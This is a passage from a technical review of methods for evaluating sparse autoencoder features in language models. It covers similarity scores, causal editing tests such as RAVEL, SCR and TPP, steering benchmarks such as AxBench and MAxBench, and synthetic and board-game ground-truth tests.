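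Le Bail and colleagues standardise the scores, so that 0 means the activating sentences are no more alike than random pairs from the same dataset, and 1 means they are one standard deviation more alike. Averaged over four datasets, ClassifSAE scored between 0.35 and 0.47 on the seven language models. The plain TopK SAE scored between 0.06 and 0.31, HI-Concept between 0.06 and 0.20, and ICA below 0.06. ConceptSHAP scored between 0.19 and 0.39 despite its weak causal results, and narrowly beat ClassifSAE on Llama (0.39 against 0.37).

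ClassifSAE's lead may come partly from its concepts being active on only about 10% of sentences, compared with 39–62% for HI-Concept's. When a concept is active on most of a dataset, the sentences that activate it can't be much more alike than sentences in the dataset as a whole.

A concept that mixes unrelated meanings can also get the same average similarity as one with a single broad meaning. Suppose half of a concept's sentences are about football and half about banking, with a similarity of 0.6 within each topic and 0.1 between them. The average is about 0.35, which a single broad topic would also get if all its sentences had a similarity of 0.35. Sentence embeddings mainly capture overall meaning, so a concept for negation or a grammatical construction could score badly even if it fired with perfect consistency. And because ConceptSim uses only sentences where the concept fires, it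 doesn't count sentences where the concept should have fired but didn't.

SentenceSim starts from sentences instead of concepts. It lists the five most active concepts for each sentence, then computes the average similarity between sentences that share exactly $k$ of the five. If the concepts capture meaning, the average should rise with $k$. Le Bail and colleagues report that sentences with the same top concepts were more alike under ClassifSAE than under the other methods. But ClassifSAE has only about two active concepts per sentence, so its top five may include concepts that barely fire.

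### The monosemanticity score for images

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Instead of dividing images into firing and non-firing, its monosemanticity score weights each image by how strongly the feature fires. Let $a_n$ be the feature's value on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image model. The score is the weighted average

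$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m} .$$

The formula printed in the paper instead divides by the number of image pairs. With that divisor, a feature that fires on few images could never approach the reported scores of 1.00. The version above also matches the paper's description of the score as a weighted average.

To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions. The majority agreed with the score in 93.5% of cases when the two features' scores differed by more than 0.8, but in only 55.7%, little better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

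CLIP's best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer tested. In SAEs with no more features than the layer had neurons, the best features scored between 0.57 and 0.73 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 0.82 and 0.86 for Matryoshka SAEs. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00 for both types. The best score is a poor way to compare widths, because a wider SAE has more chances to produce one excellent feature. A feature that fires on only two nearly identical images would also score close to 1. Across all features, Matryoshka scores improved up to four times the original width and then declined, and at 64 times they were lower overall than at the original width. Greater sparsity also raised the scores but worsened reconstruction. The share of variance explained fell from 74.9% with 50 active features to 31.3% with one.

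Scores that agree with people on one test are not necessarily interchangeable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared standard interpretability metrics for image SAEs and found that they did not correlate with each other or with an automated caption-based score that a user study had supported.

### Similar scores for random transformers

A feature can be easy to explain without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, they gave the trained model a new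 random vector every time a token occurred.

They scored 100 features per SAE, mainly with fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work by others had found a clear difference in single-layer transformers. The test covered only one family of language models, so the size of the gap in others is uncertain.

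The superposition equation suggests how a random network could produce explainable features. If an activation is $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$ with few nonzero weights, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j) .$$

The directions change while the sparse weights $a_j$ stay the same. If the input embeddings already have this structure, a random layer can preserve it, and an SAE can find it in the layer's output. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make data look sparser than it was. They do not determine which effect explains their results.

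The features themselves did differ. Those from randomised models mostly responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of $\log 8$. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but in randomised models it did not. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. High entropy alone means little, since the control's features had it too and nobody could explain them.

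A high automated score is evidence that a feature fires in a pattern someone can describe, but not that the model learned the pattern. To test whether the model learned it, an evaluator should train the same kind of SAE on a randomised copy of the model, score it the same way and report the difference. It also helps to check whether the high-scoring features respond to more than single words. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average scores can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one, not that SAEs find nothing extra in the trained one. Even a large advantage over a random model would not show that the trained model uses the feature, because these scores depend only on when a feature fires, not on what happens when someone changes it.

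## Testing features by changing them inside the model

To test the fourth claim, that people can use features to change the model, the evaluator must alter a feature's value and record the effect on the output. Features that are easy to describe or that predict a concept well often do badly on this test.

### Why a predictive feature need not control the output

Suppose an activation has two entries that are equal on every text, $x = (a, a)$, and the model's output depends only on the second. Raising the first entry then has no effect on the output, even though that entry predicts the output perfectly and a probe trained on it would imply that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1.

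*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives this example and proves a more general result. Running the model on texts shows only how the output varies among the activations those texts produce. If an edit moves the activation in a direction in which those activations don't vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

Gradients do better because they measure the model's sensitivity directly. The researchers zeroed single features in four language models. When this had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and linear probes in 17–35%. The probes read only the last token, so they often predicted no effect for features that fire earlier, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. Gradients are reliable only for moderate edits. When the researchers steered a feature by five times its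 highest observed value, most gradient predictions were off by more than half.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that influence the output. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the *output score*, they increase the feature's activation on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure the probability and rank of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens.

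One feature in the study activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Strongly increasing its activation made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and increasing its activation by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features scored high on both measures. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in the middle layers.

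### RAVEL: changing one fact but not another

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that SAEBench adapted. Suppose the goal is to change Paris's country attribute but not its language attribute. SAEBench's version has four steps.

1. The SAE encodes the model's activation at the last token of "Paris" and at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. A mask $m$, with one entry per feature, determines which values to transfer:

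$$\tilde{z}_i = (1 - m_i)\, z_i^{\text{Paris}} + m_i\, z_i^{\text{Tokyo}} .$$

3. The decoder turns $\tilde{z}$ into an activation, which replaces the original one for "Paris".
4. The model completes prompts about Paris. Asked for the country, it should now answer "Japan". Asked for the language, it should still answer "French".

The evaluator learns the mask from labelled examples. Half of them train it to change the target attribute, and the other half train it to preserve the other attributes. The test uses separate examples about the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates.

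Let $E$ be the original entity (Paris), $E'$ the source of the new values (Tokyo) and $A$ the target attribute. The *cause* score is the share of trials in which the answer about $A$ becomes the one for $E'$. The *isolation* score is the share in which answers about the other attributes remain those for $E$, averaged over those attributes. The *disentanglement* score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big] .$$

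An edit that changes nothing has a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 1, so it gets about 0.5 even though it separates no attributes. In Huang, Wu and colleagues' own experiments on Llama-2-7B, the SAE scored 0.486 on new entities and 0.468 on new prompt wordings. Replacing the whole activation scored about 0.40. The best method, which uses labelled interventions to learn a small subspace for each attribute, scored 0.601 and 0.656. The SAE was an early design with 16,384 features, and a linear classifier selected which ones to transfer. Some of the selected features may have predicted an attribute without controlling anything, which would have lowered the SAE's score.

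Learning the mask from interventions avoids that problem, but SAEs did poorly even with a learned mask in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024). The task was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. Four public SAEs struggled to match the model's individual neurons, and none came close to a supervised method.

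A low score can also reflect the model itself. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried, but they could separate language from continent. Isolation also varied by layer, rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 for the best method's "country" feature.

A high score shows that some set of features separates the attributes, but the evaluator needed thousands of labelled interventions to find that set. A flexible mask may separate the attributes even when the directions are mediocre, which could be one reason Korznikov and colleagues' near-random SAEs did almost as well as trained ones on a test of targeted edits.

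### Spurious correlation removal

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professors and nurses. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SCR in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*.

As in that experiment, the evaluator starts with a classifier, here a linear probe, that has seen only male professors and female nurses. A second probe, trained to predict gender, identifies the features to remove. If $p$ is the second probe's weight vector, feature $i$ gets the score

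$$I_i = (d_i \cdot p)\,\big(\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{female}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{male}}\big).$$

The first factor is the effect of one unit of the feature on the gender probe, and the second is the difference between the feature's average values for the two groups. A feature needs both to rank highly. The evaluator zeroes the top features, usually 20, and tests the biased probe on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. The final score is

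$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}} ,$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{ablated}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the three accuracies are 62%, 80% and 95% respectively, the removal has regained 18 of a possible 33 points, for a score of 0.55. The score is negative if the removal makes the probe worse.

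In the original version, a language model also inspected the selected features and kept only those related to the unwanted concept. SAEBench omits this step, which makes the test faster. Scores with and without the step had a correlation of 0.81.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels that the evaluator can make coincide. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), from the same 2024 paper, needs only a set of classes, such as accountants, dentists and attorneys. The evaluator trains one probe per class, selects the features that contribute most to each, and zeroes one class's features at a time. If $D_{ij}$ is the accuracy that probe $j$ loses when the evaluator zeroes the features of class $i$, then

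$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\; D_{ii} \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\; D_{ij} .$$

The formula printed in the SAEBench paper uses changes in accuracy instead of drops in accuracy, which would give a good SAE a negative score. The following example uses invented numbers and shows the accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Features set to zero | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Attorney probe |
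|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Dentist | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Attorney | 6 | 1 | 15 |

The losses on the diagonal average 20 points and the other six average 2, so the TPP score is 0.18. Most of the unintended damage comes from the attorney features, which lower the accountant probe's accuracy by 6 points.

Two different SAEs can get the same score. An SAE that loses 5 points on the diagonal and none elsewhere separates the classes perfectly but misses most of the relevant features. One that loses 25 points on the diagonal and 20 elsewhere finds the relevant features, but the classes share them. Both score 0.05, so the two averages are worth reporting separately.

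In both SCR and TPP, the evaluator adds the SAE error term back after zeroing the features, so both are removal tests and neither masks the rest of the dictionary. Both measure the effect only on the output of a linear probe. Zeroing a set of features $S$ changes that output by exactly $-\sum_{i \in S} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$, where $p$ now stands for the tested probe's weights, so the language model doesn't have to run again. This saves a lot of compute, but a good score shows control over a probe attached to the model, not over what the model writes.

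Karvonen and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy that still had its random initial weights. The SAEs from the trained model did much better on SCR but worse on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading this as a failure of TPP, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy, so the drops in accuracy are not comparable. TPP should therefore be used only to compare SAEs from the same model. In the audit, Chanin advises against using either score at all.

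### Why these tests set features to zero

RAVEL replaces feature values with those from another input, and steering methods push feature values far beyond their usual range. Karvonen and colleagues instead set features to zero in SCR and TPP because this is a stricter test of whether a concept is confined to a few features. Changing a few key features can alter a model's behaviour even if many others also carry the concept, but zeroing removes the concept completely only if the evaluator has found every feature that carries it.

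Suppose five features each add 2 to a gender probe's output, for a total of 10, and the evaluator has found only one of them. Setting that feature to a negative value that contributes −8 brings the total to 0, which looks like complete removal. Setting it to zero leaves a total of 8, which shows that most of the signal is elsewhere. Part of the signal may also be in the SAE error term, which contains what the dictionary failed to capture. Changing features leaves this term in place, so a concept can remain after its features are removed.

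The number of zeroed features therefore affects the result. SAEBench tests values from 5 to 500. The ranking of architectures is similar from 5 to 50 but no longer holds at 500, which Karvonen and colleagues consider too many features for a person to inspect.

In SAEBench's unlearning test, the evaluator finds features that fire often on text about a hazardous subject but rarely on ordinary text, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about that subject and about unrelated ones. The score is based on the largest drop in accuracy on the hazardous subject among settings that preserve at least 99% of the accuracy on unrelated subjects. Because the features are set below zero rather than just removed, a large drop does not show that they contain all of the model's information about the subject. The test also requires a model that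 can already answer questions about the subject, and Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the available question sets.

### AxBench: steering against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests free writing, unlike the tests above. It compares how well SAEs and the methods people would otherwise use make a chatbot write about a chosen concept. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE features.

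AxBench has two tasks. In *concept detection*, a method must recognise texts that contain the concept. Some of the negative examples are deliberately difficult and use a related word in a different sense. In *steering*, the chatbot responds to ordinary instructions while the evaluator adds a multiple of the method's direction to its activations. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

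$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f} ,$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A response that brings in the concept but ignores the instruction therefore gets no credit. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and measured the score on five others.

One baseline, difference-in-means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the direction. ReFT-r1, which the researchers developed, learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights. The table shows averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

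| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, and SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both detection and steering. Methods that were good at detection were not necessarily good at steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than PCA. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Even the high detection scores are not very impressive, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914.

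Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions, which tend to mention individual words and miss more abstract patterns. If a description is wrong, the evaluator tries to steer towards a concept using a feature for a different one. Prompting also has an advantage over any SAE, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions.

### Better results from better feature selection

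Arad and colleagues repeated the steering task on Gemma-2-9B and discarded features with a low output score. The SAE's steering score rose from 0.293 without filtering to 0.546 with the strictest filter at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These filtered scores are close to LoRA's (0.602 and 0.580) but only about half of prompting's (1.075 and 1.072).

The filter explains only part of the improvement over AxBench, where the SAE scored 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues' scores were higher than these even without the filter, and at layer 31 the unfiltered gain is about three quarters of the total, so something else in their set-up must have helped. Discarding a feature probably also removes its concept from the average. If so, the filtered scores cover only concepts that the SAE can steer, not all 500.

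Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with human-written labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the feature whose activation best predicted it. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

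Their concepts were simpler than AxBench's, and prompting also scored higher on them, so part of the gain reflects an easier task. But better labels also seem to matter. On the concept rating alone, SAE steering nearly matched prompting with the better labels but was clearly behind with the original descriptions. They selected each feature mainly by when it fires, and adding the output score as a filter helped only modestly. This is surprising because firing predicts control poorly elsewhere. A feature that closely matches a common topic may be unusually likely to influence the output. They still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

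Other work looks for ways to find steerable features with less computation. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the arrangement of nearby decoder directions partly predicts how strongly one has to push a feature, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. The prediction requires only the SAE's weights, but it is weaker in late layers. On Qwen3-8B, it could distinguish steerable features from the rest but could not rank the steerable ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. It finds that features whose directions resemble that of a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, and so recommends including the several narrow features that an SAE may have split a concept into.

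### MAxBench: concepts with many values

AxBench treats a concept as either present or absent. But a concept such as "animals" has many values, and a method that makes a model mention dogs every time has captured only one of them. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests ten extraction methods for this limitation, using six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four language models.

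The researchers collect activations just before the model would name an instance of the concept, as in "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". Each method uses these activations to find or select a region of activation space that represents the concept. To test whether the region also covers unfamiliar examples, the researchers hold back some instances, and in some runs a whole category such as reptiles.

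For most methods, the region consists of all points $Lq + b$, where the columns of $L$ are the method's directions, $q$ contains the coefficients and $b$ is a fixed offset. The evaluator draws random Gaussian coefficients to get a point $s$, and mixes it into the model's activation $h$ while the model responds to an ordinary instruction:

$$h' = (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha s .$$

A language model then gives the three AxBench ratings. A fourth score, for diversity, measures how evenly the responses cover different instances and categories. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four and again runs from 0 to 2.

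For the SAE, Appapogu and colleagues use existing dictionaries and rank their features by the Matthews correlation between each feature's activity and whether the text involves the concept. They keep the top 1 to 16 features, use these features' decoder directions as $L$ and set the offset $b$ to zero. The table shows the average over all six concepts for the smallest model, and the scores for days of the week for all four models.

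| Method | Six concepts, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-27B | Days, Llama-3.1-8B | Days, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, several directions with offset | 1.59 | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| PCA with offset | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Difference-in-means, one direction | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
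| Prompting | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.73 |

Prompting did poorly on the smallest model but was the best method overall on the larger ones. One method beat it on days of the week in Gemma-3-27B, with a score of 1.93. That method fits a curve through the average activations for the seven days. It needs concepts whose values have a natural order, so it could not be used for animals or plants.

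The SAE scored far below PCA, but much of the gap may come from the offset. PCA's offset is the average activation for the concept, such as "animals" or "days", so its random points are centred there, while the SAE's are centred on zero. PCA and similar methods scored much lower without their offsets. On Gemma-3-1B, adding random noise to the average activation, without any learned directions, scored 1.39, well above the SAE. This baseline did substantially worse on the other three models, so the directions matter there too.

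Gaussian coefficients are also negative half the time, whereas the feature values an SAE computes are never negative. Half of the sampled values therefore push the model away from what a feature represents. On everything except days in Gemma-3-1B, the SAE scored about the same as one-direction difference-in-means, which also had no offset. A fairer comparison with PCA would give the SAE the same offset and sample its feature values from those that occur on real text.

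## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

The tests so far don't compare an SAE's features with the true ones, which are unknown in a real language model. Researchers work around this by building artificial activations from features they have chosen, or by using models and tasks whose important concepts they already know. They also test SAEs with some parts fixed at random values, which should score low on any test that detects genuine features.

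### Activations built from known features

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is a standard set of artificial activations for testing SAEs. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. A program makes each activation in four steps.

1. It draws a random number for every feature, with some correlation between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines how often the feature fires.
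2. It applies a hierarchy. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which "golden retriever" might come under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature can stay on only if its parent is on, and only one child of the same parent can stay on.
3. It gives each active feature a strength. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector.

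The most common features fire on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on one in 2,000, with an average of 34 active at once. The features' directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between each feature and its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2B would have a similar overlap.

They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features, because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE. This makes the test harder, since an SAE with too few features tends to mix true features together, as does one with too low an L0.

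### Two truth scores

The first score, *matched cosine similarity*, compares directions. The evaluator pairs SAE features with true features one to one, choosing the set of pairs $P$ with the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \lvert \cos(d_i, f_j) \rvert ,$$

where $L$ is the number of SAE features and $N$ the number of true features. One-to-one pairing prevents an SAE from scoring well with thousands of copies of the same feature.

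The second score, *firing F1*, compares when the features are active. The evaluator takes the true feature closest in direction to each SAE feature and computes two shares. Precision is the share of the SAE feature's firings on which the true feature is present. Recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences on which the SAE feature fires. They combine as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} ,$$

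and the final score is the average over all SAE features. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because an SAE feature that never fires is 99.9% accurate for a true feature that occurs on one input in 1,000.

A feature can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose an SAE feature points exactly along "animal" but, because of feature absorption, doesn't activate on dogs. If half the animals are dogs, its cosine similarity and precision are both 1, but its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is only 0.67. Neither score falls when an SAE misses true features altogether, so an SAE with 4,096 features could get a perfect score on both while missing three quarters of the true features.

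### Better reconstruction without the true features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at several values of L0 between 15 and 45, with five random seeds for each. Matryoshka SAEs scored best against the true features, and their F1 for detecting when a feature fires peaked at about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs had similar scores. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, so no setting gave a nearly perfect classifier. Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged an F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features accurately, and the SAEs scored lower because they failed to extract it.

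Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly against the ground truth. A TopK SAE chooses its $k$ features all at once, whereas a Matching Pursuit SAE chooses them one at a time. It finds the decoder direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

To test how overlap between features affects Matching Pursuit SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance even though their truth scores fell, while the other SAEs explained less.

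A rough calculation suggests why. The best match for a random vector among 4,096 random directions accounts for about 1% of the vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 6% in 256. A Matching Pursuit SAE with an L0 of 25 picks 25 directions in turn, each to match the remaining error. When the directions far outnumber the dimensions, it can therefore build a good approximation from directions that had no part in producing the activation.

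The contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the hierarchy, the correlations and the firing rates. But when they made each feature's strength vary much more, older SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best matched cosine similarity, and the researchers do not know why.

### A more crowded test

Korznikov and colleagues used a simpler but more crowded data set, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. The features fire independently, and an average of 20 are active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so its width and sparsity matched the data. They measured each true feature's cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction.

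In the first version, every feature is equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK matched only three true features with a similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the problem was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of active features on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions than limiting the average.

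In the second version, the most common features fire on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

These SAEs would score higher if they were judged by the share of firings they cover rather than the share of features they recover. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that recovers 8% of the features may therefore cover about half of the firings. This is little help to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour, because the SAE would probably have missed its feature.

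Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench. The table shows explained variance and the average similarity between each true feature and its closest SAE feature.

| SAE | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | Similarity, $k = 20$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ | Similarity, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
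| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs come last here, although they came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own results. The two teams used different similarity scores and trained their SAEs differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their Matryoshka SAEs an extra loss term to revive dead features, and they did not test ordinary TopK. So even when the right answer is known, a ranking of architectures can depend on how researchers trained and scored them.

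At $k = 20$, explained variance and similarity rank the four SAEs in the same order. Reconstruction error can therefore help rank similar SAEs, even when a good value does not show that any of them found the true features. For some methods, such as Matching Pursuit, even the ranking fails.

### What artificial data can show about real models

In these artificial data sets, an SAE can reconstruct the data well without finding the true features. Good reconstruction alone therefore can't prove that an SAE has found a real model's true features either.

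*SynthSAEBench* presents its test as a minimum standard, because SAEs assume that features are linear directions and the artificial data satisfy this assumption exactly. An SAE architecture that fails on these data is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be only partly true.

This argument works only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways, such as how much the features overlap. Suppose $s$ features are active with strength 1, and their directions are random in $n$ dimensions. A reading along the direction of an absent feature should be zero, but the active features typically shift it by about $\sqrt{s/n}$.

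| Setting | Active features | Dimensions | Typical disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues' data | 20 | 100 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B, if 200 features are active | 200 | 2,304 | 0.29 |
| SynthSAEBench | 34 | 768 | 0.21 |

With a disturbance of 0.45, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would give a reading of at least 1, twice the number of features present. An SAE's encoder takes one reading per feature, so it would struggle to identify the active ones even with perfect directions. This confusion should be rare in SynthSAEBench. The Gemma figure uses Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's rough estimate of the best L0, and real directions are not random, so it indicates only that Korznikov and colleagues' data may be more crowded than a real model. The lack of correlations and hierarchy makes their data easier in another respect.

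Success on artificial data suggests that a method can find features in a real model if the model's activations resemble the artificial ones. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or whether all of them are linear directions. An SAE could therefore pass the test and still fail on a real model.

Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma-2-2B, and concluded that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simple data. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. If standard tests can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, similar scores don't show that TopK failed to find them.

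### Board games

Board games offer a middle ground, with a real trained network and concepts that researchers can list in advance. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. Linear probes can read the position of the pieces from the activations almost perfectly. Since neither model was ever shown the board, both must compute the position from the moves.

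The researchers defined a yes-or-no property for every combination of piece and square, such as "there is a knight on f3". This gives 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello. They then computed two scores.

*Coverage* finds the SAE feature that best predicts each property, as measured by F1, and averages these F1 scores over all the properties. *Board reconstruction* combines features. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every feature that is at least 95% precise for a property, meaning that the property holds at least 95% of the time when the feature fires. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the property holds whenever any of these features fires, and compute the F1 of the predicted board.

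Suppose ten features each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never on other positions. Together they identify every position with a knight on f3, but each has a precision of 1 and a recall of only 0.1, so the best one contributes just 0.18 to coverage. The table gives the best score for each method.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
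|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs found most of the information about the board but rarely had a single accurate feature for a given piece and square. Both scores clearly separate trained models from random ones, which average automated interpretability scores can fail to do. SAEs with 8,192 features also scored higher than SAEs with 4,096, although the usual measures, L0 and loss recovered, were about the same for both.

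Researchers still choose the properties, which may differ from the model's own features. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable features usually tracked "my king" and "your king" rather than the white and black kings. They avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White's move. In a less familiar subject, researchers might not notice such a mismatch, and a good SAE would get a low score.

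### Supervised dictionaries

For language tasks, researchers can use labels to build a reference dictionary. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) does this for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", a type that Li and Janson also gave GPT-2 small. Earlier research had found that the model relies on the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the names first appear.

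The feature for a given attribute value is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. The reconstruction adds up the relevant features:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + u_{\text{recipient = Mary}} + u_{\text{giver = John}} + u_{\text{order = recipient first}} .$$

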